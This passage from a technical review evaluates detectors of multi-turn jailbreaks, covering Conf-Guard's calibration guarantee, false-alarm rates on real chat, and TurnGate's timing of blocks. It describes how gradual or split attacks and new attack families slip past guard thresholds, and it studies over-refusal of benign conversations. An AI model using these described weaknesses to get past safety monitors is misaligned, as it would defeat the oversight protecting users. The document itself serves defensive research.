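To set the threshold, the developer needs $n$ malicious conversations, each labeled with the first exchange, if any, in which the chatbot gives an unsafe reply. Let $m_i$ be the highest risk score in conversation $i$ up to and including that exchange. A threshold stops the attack in time if it is no higher than $m_i$. A conversation with no unsafe reply counts as stopped, whatever its scores.

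The developer then chooses a target $\gamma$, such as 0.9. Conf-Guard sets $\hat\lambda$ to the $k$-th highest of the values $m_1, \dots, m_n$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)\gamma \rceil.$$

With 178 attacks and a target of 0.9, $k$ is 162, so the threshold stops at least 162 of the 178 in time. For a new attack, the guarantee is

$$P(m_{n+1} \ge \hat\lambda) \ge \gamma.$$

The proof uses ranks. If the new attack is exchangeable with the known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being among the top $k$ is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $\gamma$. Exchangeability applies to whole conversations, so the proof still holds if an attacker adapts from one turn to the next. The developer must also have chosen the scoring method without using the calibration attacks.

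The guarantee leaves several things open:

- It is an average over possible calibration sets as well as attacks. With 178 attacks and a target of 90%, standard theory puts the true rate for a particular set between about 87% and 94% nine times out of ten.
- It holds for any number of calibration attacks, but with fewer than nine and a target of 90%, $k$ is larger than $n$. Conf-Guard can then keep its promise only by stopping every conversation immediately.
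- It applies to each conversation separately. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per conversation who starts ten independent ones has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.
- It says nothing about false refusals, the benign conversations that Conf-Guard stops, because calibration uses only attacks.

### How Conf-Guard scores a conversation

The number of benign conversations Conf-Guard stops depends on the risk score. Zhang and colleagues combine an existing classifier's probability that a reply is harmful with an outlier score, which is the average distance between the reply's vector and the five nearest vectors in a set of benign replies. Conf-Guard can add the two scores or give each its own threshold. With separate thresholds, it can stop a conversation when either score crosses its threshold or only when both do. If both must cross, each needs a detection target of 95% to guarantee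 90% overall, because the two scores may miss entirely different attacks.

The theorem allows the score to use the whole history, but in the experiments only the guard model Nemotron and one version of Llama Guard 3 received earlier exchanges. On one synthetic test, at a false-refusal rate of 5%, 73.1% of attacks got past Llama Guard 3 with the history and 47.6% without it. On the tests with human-written attacks from MHJ, the history changed Llama Guard 3's result by less than four percentage points.

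The best versions on MHJ combined the outlier score with WildGuard, a guard model that received only the latest exchange. With this combination, Conf-Guard works much like a method that takes the maximum of the turn scores, and it has the same weakness against requests split into harmless-looking parts.

### What the guarantee costs on real conversations

Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard on MHJ attacks and benign WildChat conversations. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing replies to the attacks, once with its normal behaviour and once with instructions to comply with the final request. They also used Gemini and GPT models to generate synthetic attacks and benign conversations. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at different false-refusal rates, with WildGuard as the classifier.

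| False refusals | MHJ, compliant model | MHJ, normal model | Synthetic Gemini, compliant | Synthetic GPT, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.3% | 44.2% | 22.6% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 47.2% | 19.8% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 36.0% | 16.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% |

The attack success rate was lower for the normal model (19.8%) than for the compliant one (47.2%) at least partly because the normal model resists many attacks without help. With classifiers that stopped almost nothing, only 44 of 86 attacks (51.2%) succeeded against it. Conf-Guard reduced that to 17, which is nearly two in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

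On the compliant test, a false-refusal rate of 5% corresponded to a target of only 44.5%. The guarantee is real, but a developer who wanted a 90% target on this test would probably have to refuse well over 15% of the WildChat conversations, because 19.1% of attacks still succeeded when 15% were refused.

These rates are also imprecise. The compliant test had only 89 benign conversations, so a 1% false-refusal rate is less than one conversation. Four false refusals, the most that stays below 5%, are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues also found these operating points on the test set itself, and they say a real service should fix its target beforehand.

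The outlier score may also partly reflect which model wrote a reply, because its benign examples came from WildChat, while Gemini wrote all the replies to the attacks.

### When attackers change

Conf-Guard's guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of attack, but its threshold may still catch many of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on three others, including Crescendo. Detection met the target with most classifiers but fell short with some, such as Llama Prompt Guard 2. All the attacks came from one synthetic generator, so a human attacker's new method could differ from the calibration attacks much more than these three did.

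Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect when attackers have changed methods, so that a service knows its calibration is out of date. They define a source as one attack method used on one model. For each attack prompt $x_r$ and known source $j$, they calculate $p_j(x_r)$, roughly the share of that source's known prompts that are at least as unusual. They then average the evidence over the last ten prompts and keep the smallest average:

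$$C_t = \min_j \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_j(x_r).$$

If a known source produced the prompts, $C_t$ usually averages about 1. If every $p_j$ is 0.02, $C_t$ is 3.9, and no known source explains the prompts well. The detector raises an alarm only when $C_t$ stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, which removes most chance crossings. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources, while an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%.

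The method takes only attack prompts as input, so a service would first have to separate attacks from its ordinary traffic. This is hardest for the new attacks that the method is meant to reveal.

### When users change

Conf-Guard's guarantee still holds if benign conversations change, but false refusals can then rise without warning. If the threshold is instead set on benign data, its false-alarm rate holds only while users resemble those in the calibration set.

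Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well such thresholds transfer between sets of benign prompts. They set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. MTK, the detector that compares a prompt with stored references, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of the prompts.

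Sampling error explains only part of this. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. MTK also includes Dolly prompts in its benign references, which lowers Dolly's scores and therefore the threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe, the gradient method that Sheta and colleagues adapted, doesn't use Dolly that way and its rate still reached 30.4%.

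Thresholds from ToxicChat and WildChat transferred better, though imperfectly, between the two datasets, but detectors using them caught fewer attacks. For a linear probe on Llama-2, average detection across twelve attack families fell from 95.4% with the Dolly threshold to 70.5% with the ToxicChat one. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, none of the detectors that use a chat model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection.

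A small shift in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks from one family a detector catches. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. In a test set of 500 benign prompts, those rates differ by 11 prompts. This jump can't be inferred from the family's AUROC of 0.942.

All of this evidence concerns single prompts and published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors. Sheta and colleagues found a larger failure with conversations. A threshold for their three-turn gradient score flagged 16 of 183 synthetic benign conversations but 1,817 of 2,000 WildChat conversations (90.9%). They had chosen the threshold to maximise F1 on a set with almost three times as many attacks as benign conversations, which gave false alarms little weight.

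With a new threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, the three-turn score caught only 40% of the MHJ attacks, and the single-turn score caught 51%. Thresholds did not transfer between chat models either. When the gradients came from Qwen2.5, the Llama 3.1 threshold flagged between 38.8% and 82.9% of the same WildChat conversations, depending on how many turns the score covered.

Sheta and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on the service's own benign traffic and repeating this for each model. Unlabelled traffic will contain some attacks, but if they make up one conversation in 1,000, they can be at most a tenth of the highest-scoring 1%. A developer can therefore set a 1% threshold on unlabelled traffic with little error, but for a 0.1% threshold, someone would need to check the highest-scoring conversations first.

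## Do these detectors raise fewer false alarms on ordinary chat?

Misleading cues can make a detector flag harmless conversations as well as miss new attacks, so removing them could reduce both errors. Mishra and colleagues say family-adversarial training reduced CRA-Net's false alarms on ordinary chat to zero. Their other results don't support this claim, because the training apparently increased false alarms with two of the three benchmark versions they used to set thresholds.

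### CRA-Net on ShareGPT

Mishra and colleagues tested two versions of CRA-Net on about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations with 2 to 16 user turns, excluding any that contained unsafe keywords. The length-only network had only the length term, while the family-adversarial network also had the family term. They set each network's threshold to catch 90% of attacks in the validation set of its own benchmark. The table gives the share of ShareGPT chats that each network flagged.

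| Benchmark | Length-only network | Family-adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| Original, three families | 0% or 11.6% | 60% or 0% |
| Paraphrased, three families | 20% | 0% |
| Paraphrased, five families | 80% | 100% |

The claim depends on the middle row. With 1,000 chats, sampling error is at most about three percentage points either way, so the large differences between rows come from the networks and their thresholds.

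The first row has two figures for each network because Mishra and colleagues' table and text give different rates. The length-only network flagged no chats according to the table but 11.6% according to the text, while the family-adversarial network flagged 60% according to the table but none according to the text. The table is probably right, because a footnote attributes the 60% to many chats scoring close to the threshold of 0.667, with the highest at about 0.74. The table's caption also describes the 11.6% as "previously reported", so the text may describe an earlier run. If so, when the experiment was repeated, the length-only network's rate fell from 11.6% to zero and the family-adversarial network's rose from zero to 60%.

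According to the footnote, the alarms disappear with the paraphrased benchmark because the threshold moves to 0.697. But a chat with a score of 0.74 would still be above that threshold, so the network trained on the paraphrased benchmark must also have given the chats lower scores. Mishra and colleagues see an advantage in the family-adversarial threshold moving by only 0.03 between the two benchmarks, while the length-only threshold fell from 0.99 to 0.64. However, a steady threshold doesn't help if the scores of ordinary chats cross it.

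A detector's false alarm rate on benign twins doesn't reliably predict its rate on ordinary chat. The family-adversarial network flagged 17.5% of the twins and none of the chats on the paraphrased benchmark, but 29% of the twins and, according to the table, 60% of the chats on the original benchmark.

The comparison also lacks a network with neither adversarial term, so the fall from 20% to zero could be another case of the family term undoing damage done by the length term. Mishra and colleagues report no ShareGPT result that would test this.

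The reported false-alarm rate for the weighted sum of topic drift, disclosure and declining refusal is zero at thresholds of 0.994 and 0.643. These are the length-only network's thresholds, which suggests a mistake, because each method was supposed to have its own. The weighted sum could reach 0.994 only if all three signals were almost at their maximum. For drift, the conversation's vector would have to point in nearly the opposite direction from its starting point. Almost no conversation, attack or not, could raise an alarm at that threshold, so a false-alarm rate of zero is little evidence of a good detector without the detection rate at the same threshold.

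### The same networks at equal detection rates

Comparing the two networks at the same detection rate is fairer. Mishra and colleagues' test with CoSafe attacks and 222 ShareGPT chats allows this, although all of its conversations have just three user turns. At thresholds that caught 90% of the attacks, the length-only network flagged 36 of the chats (16.2%) and the family-adversarial network flagged 34 (15.3%), so the family term made almost no difference.

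The three-turn chats also suggest that length affects false alarms. The length-only network flagged 1.8% of them at its synthetic threshold, compared with 20% or 80% of the larger sample, depending on the benchmark. The longer chats in that sample probably account for most of the difference. CRA-Net gives a conversation the highest score it reaches after any exchange, so another exchange can raise the result but never lower it. A breakdown of the larger sample by length would test this explanation, but Mishra and colleagues don't provide one.

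### Moving the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492

With five families, the family-adversarial network flagged every chat at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492, so all 1,000 chats scored within 0.016 of each other. Mishra and colleagues recommend the 0.492 threshold for deployment and report that it catches every attack in the benchmark's test set.

The threshold of 0.492 was sensibly chosen to limit false alarms on ordinary chat, but the false-alarm rate was measured on the same chats used to choose it. A threshold above the highest score in a sample of ordinary chats always gives zero false alarms on that sample.

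This reuse probably does little harm for new chats from the same source, because a new chat has only about a 0.1% chance of scoring higher than all 1,000.

A service's own conversations may differ more from the sample, partly because the sample excludes chats with unsafe keywords. CRA-Net's inputs include the probability that a reply is a refusal and a risk score from a message-level filter. Both are likely to be higher when people discuss drugs, violence or illness. The keyword filter would remove many of these conversations, which are the ones most likely to score above 0.492.

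A narrow band of scores is not a fault in itself, because the scale is arbitrary. The gap between the highest-scoring chat and the lowest-scoring attack matters, but Mishra and colleagues don't publish it. Still, a shift of 0.016 in the scores of ordinary chats would take the detector from no false alarms to flagging every chat. In another of their tests, a network with neither adversarial term ranked every attack above all 132 ordinary chats, but its scores were so close to 1 that its threshold flagged every chat.

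The detection rates that Mishra and colleagues list, 90% at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, are harder to explain. On a fixed set of attacks, raising one network's threshold can't increase the number it catches, because every attack that scores at least 0.492 also scores at least 0.476.

The 90% may be the target from the validation set, copied into a column of test results, but this would not fully explain the mismatch. The validation and test sets each contain about 200 attacks, drawn at random from the same benchmark. About 20 validation attacks would have scored below 0.476, while all 200 test attacks scored at least 0.492. If one attack in ten scores below 0.476, the chance that none of 200 does is $0.9^{200}$, less than one in a billion. The two rows may come from different training runs, or one may be wrong. Either way, the result of no false alarms and perfect detection needs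 to be reproduced before a service relies on it.

If the figures are right, they are the best evidence that the family term helps. When Mishra and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% in the same way, the length-only network needed a threshold of 0.774 and caught only 64% of the attacks. But these attacks were synthetic and came from families in the training data. Mishra and colleagues don't report how many of the CoSafe attacks the family-adversarial network catches at a threshold of 0.492.

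### Does ordinary chat act as another family?

Mishra and colleagues explain the zero by arguing that family-adversarial training makes the encoder insensitive to the surface features of each family, "including 'benign chat' as an implicit family". But the family classifier had labels only for the benchmark's families, and the training data contained no ShareGPT chats. The family term therefore did not directly train the encoder's representation of ordinary chat.

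The family term could affect false alarms indirectly. If the encoder has learned that long replies indicate one attack family, and ordinary chats also contain long replies, removing that feature would reduce false alarms. But the term could also remove a feature that had separated ordinary chats from attacks, which would increase them. False-alarm rates vary from zero to 100%, which fits an effect that depends on the features removed better than it fits a general insensitivity to chat.

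If ordinary chat acted as a hidden family, false alarms should increase, because its vectors would overlap with those of training families in which half the conversations are attacks.

The more direct remedy is to include ordinary chats among the benign training examples, as Hu and colleagues do. Testing the family term properly would require several training runs with and without it, and separate chat samples for setting thresholds and measuring false alarms. Mishra and colleagues publish only one run for each network.

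### The gradient score on synthetic and real chat

The gradient score that Sheta and colleagues tested did far better against synthetic chat than against real chat. It comes from GradSafe, which pairs the input $x$ with a reply that begins "Sure" and computes the gradient of the chat model's loss on that reply. It uses only the parameters $\theta_S$ on which safe and unsafe prompts differ most, and compares the result with $g$, the average gradient for known unsafe prompts:

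$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x),\, g\big).$$

A conversation's score is the highest score among its windows of user turns. With five user turns and a window of three, the windows cover turn 1, turns 1–2, turns 1–3, turns 2–4 and turns 3–5.

The AUROC for distinguishing the MHJ attacks from the 183 conversations that Gemini wrote was 0.984 with a three-turn window and 0.978 with the full history in one window. The 2,000 WildChat conversations in the realistic test include 740 with two or three user turns, 680 of medium length and 580 that are long.

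The table gives the AUROC against these WildChat conversations. The chat model is Llama 3.1 8B, except in the last column.

| User turns per window | MHJ attacks | MHJ attacks caught at 10% false alarms | Successful Crescendo attacks | MHJ attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.757 | – | – | 0.565 |
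| 5 | 0.750 | – | – | 0.563 |
| 7 | 0.736 | – | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.316 | 0.591 |

The MHJ attacks and their scores were the same in both tests, so the fall from 0.984 to 0.761 comes entirely from the benign conversations. Sheta and colleagues don't report a synthetic result for the single-turn window, so it is unclear how much the best setting's performance fell.

The threshold from the synthetic test flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations and, judging by the published F1 score, about 98% of the attacks, so on real chat it hardly distinguished attacks from other conversations. Scoring the full history did no better, with false alarms rising from 15.3% to 90.7%.

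Average precision, another measure of ranking, fell from 0.995 to 0.428, but this exaggerates the change in ranking quality. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common attacks are. Attacks made up 75% of the synthetic test and 21% of the WildChat test, so even a random ranking's average precision would have fallen from about 0.75 to 0.21.

Some of the WildChat alarms may be correct, because Sheta and colleagues kept the jailbreak templates they found in the sample, though they don't say how many there were. If 40 of the 2,000 conversations were real jailbreaks and all 40 raised alarms, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% would really be 8.2%. An error of that size can't explain a rate of 91%.

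They attribute the decline with longer windows to dilution, in which harmless turns add gradients that point in unrelated directions and pull the total away from $g$. The paired difference between one-turn and three-turn windows is 0.049 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.064), so the advantage of short windows on this model is unlikely to be chance. Dilution doesn't explain the Qwen results, where the full history did best but no window size caught more than 14.5% of the attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate.

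Three attempts to reduce the overlap with real chat also failed:

- Subtracting or normalising by a score for the surrounding context lowered the AUROC from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717.
- Removing gradient directions common in benign conversations lowered it from 0.779 to 0.704, in a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 benign conversations.
- Building $g$ from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts lowered it from 0.781 to 0.751, but this pilot had only 20 conversations of each kind.

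The second result suggests that ordinary conversations and attacks share some of the gradient directions the detector relies on. Removing what is typical of benign chat would then also remove some of the evidence of an attack, much as hiding the attack family can.

Llama Guard 3 did even worse on the same data. With a three-turn window and a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, it caught only 8.4% of the MHJ attacks, so it flagged ordinary conversations more often than attacks. The test gave it only the user turns, although it can also assess replies, so the result doesn't measure its performance in normal use.

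### A medical classifier tested on single prompts

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, report a 45% false-alarm rate for a classifier that checks messages to a medical chatbot. They started with PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 risky prompts that a patient might send, covering harmful medical advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, health misinformation and discrimination. They turned each prompt into a four-turn attack in which the user responds to the chatbot's answers with urgency, claims of authority or emotional pressure.

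The classifier is GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to assign each message to one of the five categories or to "benign". Its errors were measured on 464 of the original prompts and 100 safe prompts from XSTest, a test suite for mistaken refusals. XSTest's safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, only look harmful.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts missed | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
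|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.4% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.9% | 16% |

With only 100 safe prompts, the 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate run from about 35% to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 9% to 25% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet raised fewer false alarms and also missed fewer harmful prompts, so GPT-4.1-mini's high false-alarm rate isn't simply a result of catching more harmful prompts.

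Sheoran and Hao conclude that a deployed system would wrongly flag nearly half of clearly safe patient queries. The test can't support this, because XSTest's prompts were written to provoke mistakes and don't come from patients. The rate for real patients could be lower, since many of their questions contain nothing alarming. It could also be higher, because the harmful set includes questions an ordinary patient might ask, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A classifier that flags those will probably flag many similar questions from people who want information.

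The 45% isn't a rate for conversations either. Sheoran and Hao ran the classifier on every turn of the four-turn attacks, with the earlier turns included, but they ran no harmless four-turn conversations. The classifier also missed 5.4% of the harmful prompts in the first test but only 0.9% of the same prompts when they were the opening turns in the second. Sheoran and Hao don't explain the difference. If the instructions or settings changed, the false-alarm rate may have changed too.

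After a false alarm, the system still passes the message to the chatbot, with a tag that names the suspected category and the behaviour expected of it. Sheoran and Hao didn't test how the tag affects answers to harmless questions, so the share of false alarms that lead to over-refusal is unknown.

### Why single-prompt suites can't settle the question

A low false-alarm rate on XSTest would not show that a detector is safe to run on ordinary chat. XSTest uses single prompts, which have no history and so can't trigger false alarms that depend on how a conversation develops. Mishra and colleagues' weighted sum flagged all 120 ShareGPT chats in a sample, but at the same threshold it raised no false alarms on CoSafe's single-turn conversations, so it would have scored perfectly on a suite of single prompts. JDPI, Qiu and Li's detector, flagged twice as many harmless cipher examples when they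 arrived turn by turn, even with the history included, as when they arrived as complete prompts.

Ordinary chat also causes false alarms for reasons that a test suite may not cover. XSTest, for example, checks whether a detector overreacts to alarming words. Corll found different causes among the 121 false alarms that a pattern-based detector raised on 10,000 WildChat conversations, including role-play where the user gave the chatbot a character, talk of switching the chatbot to another mode, and fiction with authority figures.

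Corll's other 66 benign conversations caused no false alarms. Sixty of them each contain one injected attack message, which Corll counts as benign because the detector is supposed to ignore isolated suspicious phrases. Corll takes the absence of false alarms as confirmation that it does. But even if the true rate were 1.2%, as on WildChat, 66 conversations would produce no false alarms about 45% of the time. A suite of 100 prompts has nearly the same problem.

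High rates on such suites are equally hard to interpret. A detector that flags 45% of XSTest might flag very few people asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. XSTest can show whether a detector flags harmless prompts because of their wording, but only a large sample of multi-turn chats can show how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary users.

### Comparing the rates

The table lists the false-alarm rates from different studies. The detection rates are for the same thresholds, but they aren't comparable between studies because each study used its own attacks.

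| Detector | Benign set and size | Threshold rule | Similar chats in training? | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-adversarial CRA-Net, three families (Mishra and colleagues) | ShareGPT without unsafe keywords, about 1,000 | Catch 90% of synthetic attacks | No | 0% | 90% (target) |
| Family-adversarial CRA-Net, five families | Same chats | Catch 90% of synthetic attacks | No | 100% | 90% (listed) |
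| Family-adversarial CRA-Net, five families | Same chats | Limit false alarms on these chats | No, but they set the threshold | 0% | 100% (listed) |
| Gradient score, three-turn window (Sheta and colleagues) | WildChat, 2,000 | Best F1 with synthetic chats | No | 90.9% | 98% |
| Gradient score, single turns | Same chats | Flag 10% of these chats | No, but they set the threshold | 10% | 50.8% |
| Two-level encoder (Hu and colleagues) | Open-domain chat, sensitive topics and hard negatives, 8,182 | Fixed at 0.5 | Yes | 2.8% | 92.1% |
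| Pattern-based rule (Corll) | Nearly all WildChat, 10,066 | Fixed at 0.7 | Uses fixed text patterns | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| Conf-Guard with WildGuard, compliant model (Zhang and colleagues) | WildChat, 89 | Chosen on the test set | Yes, as benign references | 5% | 52.8% |
| JDPI with history (Qiu and Li) | Harmless cipher conversations, 328 | Best accuracy on complete prompts | Yes, from the same dataset | 22.0% | 95.8% |
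| GPT-4.1-mini classifier (Sheoran and Hao) | XSTest single prompts, 100 | None; the model outputs a label | No task-specific training | 45% | 94.6% |

The differences between rows reflect the benign sets and thresholds as much as the detectors. The gradient score has a false-alarm rate of 10% in one row and 90.9% in another on the same WildChat conversations, and much of that gap comes from the choice of threshold. The last two rows contain no ordinary chat. In three other rows, the researchers chose the threshold on the same conversations they used to report the rate.

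Corll's false alarm rate of 1.2% is the most precise figure for real chat, with a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. However, the detector searches for fixed patterns and caught none of a separate set of Crescendo-style attacks. A detector can therefore raise few false alarms on ordinary chat and still miss a whole family of attacks.

Hu and colleagues' encoder has the best combination of the two rates on a large test, but it was trained on other conversations from the same four open-domain collections used in that test. Even if all its false alarms came from the 3,466 conversations with real users in WildChat and ShareGPT, its false-alarm rate on those conversations would be 6.7%. The rate might be higher on a service whose users differ from those in these collections, but the service could also train the detector on its own logs.

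Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% on Claude's production traffic. This is far lower than any nonzero rate in the table, but it covers only one kind of harm and counts single queries.

The evidence therefore favours training and calibrating on realistic chat over hiding the attack family as a way to reduce false alarms. The two approaches could still work together, but none of these studies tested whether adding a family term to an encoder also trained on ordinary chat reduces false alarms further.

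## At which turn should the system act, and what should it do?

A detector can label a finished conversation correctly but too late, because the user may already have the harmful reply. Acting at the first hint of risk avoids this, but a gradual attack often opens with questions that a student or a security engineer might also ask, so an early block stops those users too.

Researchers disagree about how to score timing. Hu and colleagues count an earlier first alarm on an attack as better. Zhang and colleagues call early stops overly conservative, but Conf-Guard's guarantee covers only late stops. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, ICML 2026) penalises stopping either too early or too late. Its detector, TurnGate, checks each reply before the user sees it and tries to block the first one that, together with earlier replies, would give the user enough help to cause harm.

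### Why the right moment depends on the reply

Suppose a harmful goal requires four facts, and a user sends the same four messages to three chatbots. The table shows how many facts each chatbot has revealed after each exchange.

| Exchange | User's message | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for an overview | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks how one stage works | 2 | 2 | 1 |
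| 3 | Asks why that stage can fail | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Asks for a summary | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A user sends the same messages, with the same aim, to three chatbots. The system should block chatbot A's third reply and chatbot B's fourth. It doesn't need to block any of chatbot C's replies, because C answers only in general terms. A detector that receives only the user's messages has the same input in all three cases, so it must act at the same exchange each time. Acting at the third exchange is on time for A, too early for B and unnecessary for C. Waiting until the fourth is too late for A.

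### The stopping problem

Let $x_t$ be the conversation so far, including the proposed reply at exchange $t$, and let $g$ be the harmful goal. Shen and colleagues set $\text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1$ if a capable person could achieve $g$ with the information in $x_t$. The closure turn is the first exchange at which this is true:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}.$$

If it never happens, $t^* = \infty$. The detector doesn't know $g$ and has to judge from the conversation alone. At each exchange it passes or blocks the reply, and a block ends the conversation. If the first block comes at exchange $\eta$, the outcomes have these values:

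| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Benign conversation, no block | $+u_{\text{ben}}$ |
| Benign conversation, any block | $-c_{\text{fp}}$ |
| Attack, block at the closure turn | $+u_{\text{hit}}$ |
| Attack, block before the closure turn | $-c_{\text{early}}\,(1-\phi)$ |
| Attack, later block or none | $-c_{\text{miss}}$ |

The number $\phi$ gives partial credit for an early block. In one version, $\phi = \eta/t^*$, so a block at exchange 2 when the closure turn is 4 gets half credit and half the full penalty.

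Blocking a real attacker early counts against the detector, even though it affects no harmless user, because a harmless user could have sent the same messages up to that point.

### Building the dataset and training TurnGate

Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a known closure turn to train a detector, so they built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) from 400 harmful and 400 benign starting requests about chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful request, an automated attacker searched a tree of possible conversations, trying several next messages, following the promising branches and backing up after refusals. A judge model determined when the replies were sufficient, and a second model rechecked that exchange. The same program pursued each benign request until it had a full answer. The benign requests share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. MTID has 20 conversations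 per request, for a total of 8,000 attacks and 8,000 benign conversations.

Every benign conversation automatically gets $t^* = \infty$ because it started from a harmless request. In one published example, the user starts with the sociology of drug trafficking and ends with blind spots in border enforcement. Shen and colleagues describe a second check only for the attacks, so some replies in the benign half could be more useful to a criminal than the labels imply.

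TurnGate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Shen and colleagues first trained it to label each exchange "pass" or "block", giving more weight to exchanges where the decision matters more. They then used reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations. For each decision, they computed an advantage, which measures how good the decision was once its consequences are included:

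$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{R}_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_t$ is the normalised reward for the decision at exchange $t$, and $\gamma\lambda$ discounts later rewards. A decision to pass an early exchange therefore gets some of the credit if the system later blocks at the right time, or some of the blame if it misses the attack.

### How well TurnGate times its blocks

Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate on conversations whose starting requests they had kept out of training. The last four rows of the table are for versions of Qwen3-4B trained in different ways.

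| Detector | Benign conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with replies | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| One label per conversation | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| One label per exchange | 7.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
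| The same, weighted | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

The version trained with one label per conversation missed few attacks, but it blocked most of them early and also blocked 39.1% of the benign conversations. With one label per exchange, "block" is correct only once in each attack and never in a benign conversation. The unweighted version probably missed so many attacks because that label is so rare.

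The last two rows show what reinforcement learning added, because the two systems affect benign conversations nearly equally. Reinforcement learning cut the share of missed attacks by 20.2 percentage points, but about two thirds of that gain came from early blocks. On average, TurnGate's early blocks came about two exchanges too soon, when the conversation was less than halfway to the closure turn. TurnGate is therefore much better at stopping attacks than at finding the exact turn to block.

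The results give little direct evidence that including the reply helps. GPT-5.2 missed far fewer attacks when it received only the user's messages, but it also blocked twice as many benign conversations and had a different prompt. Shen and colleagues did not train a version of TurnGate without the replies, which would have isolated the effect of including them.

The 16.6% false-alarm rate was measured on hard negatives, so it is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary chat. The 1,200 benign test conversations also came from only 60 starting requests, which makes the rate less precise than 1,200 independent conversations would. If conversations from the same request tend to get the same decision, sampling error could be as large as nine percentage points either way.

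### New domains, attackers and target models

Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one domain and tested it on the other.

| Test domain | Training domain | Benign conversations blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 13.7% | 50.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 26.1% | 41.2% |

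Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but misses more than doubled in both directions, and false blocks on chemistry rose tenfold. In their own domains, the single-domain detectors blocked far fewer benign conversations than the combined TurnGate did overall, and they missed about the same share of attacks. Shen and colleagues don't explain why training on both domains made false blocks more common.

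TurnGate was tested live against the same attack program that had produced the training data. The program could react to blocks by backing up and trying another route. With five attempts per request, 26% of attacks succeeded. With 25 attempts, just under 68% succeeded, compared with about 77% against one of the alternatives.

TurnGate also reduced attack success in 10 of 12 categories from other benchmarks. The project page, *TurnGate* (2026), lists reductions as large as 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. One of the two categories without improvement was malware and hacking, which is surprising for a detector trained on cybersecurity. TurnGate was trained only on conversations with GPT-5.2, but it also lowered attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains were smaller against a different attack program. Shen and colleagues do not report the effect on benign conversations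 in any of these live tests, so part of the protection could come from blocking more readily.

### Is an earlier alarm better?

SafeDream, the detector that Yan and colleagues built in April 2026, aims to raise an alarm before the chatbot gives in. They define the compliance point $c$ as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers flag as harmful. If the first alarm comes at exchange $t^{\text{det}}$, the detection lead is

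$$\text{Lead} = c - t^{\text{det}}.$$

The lead rewards exactly what TurnGate's score penalises. Suppose that compliance and closure both occur at exchange 4:

| First alarm at exchange | Lead | TurnGate's credit, $\eta/t^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 |

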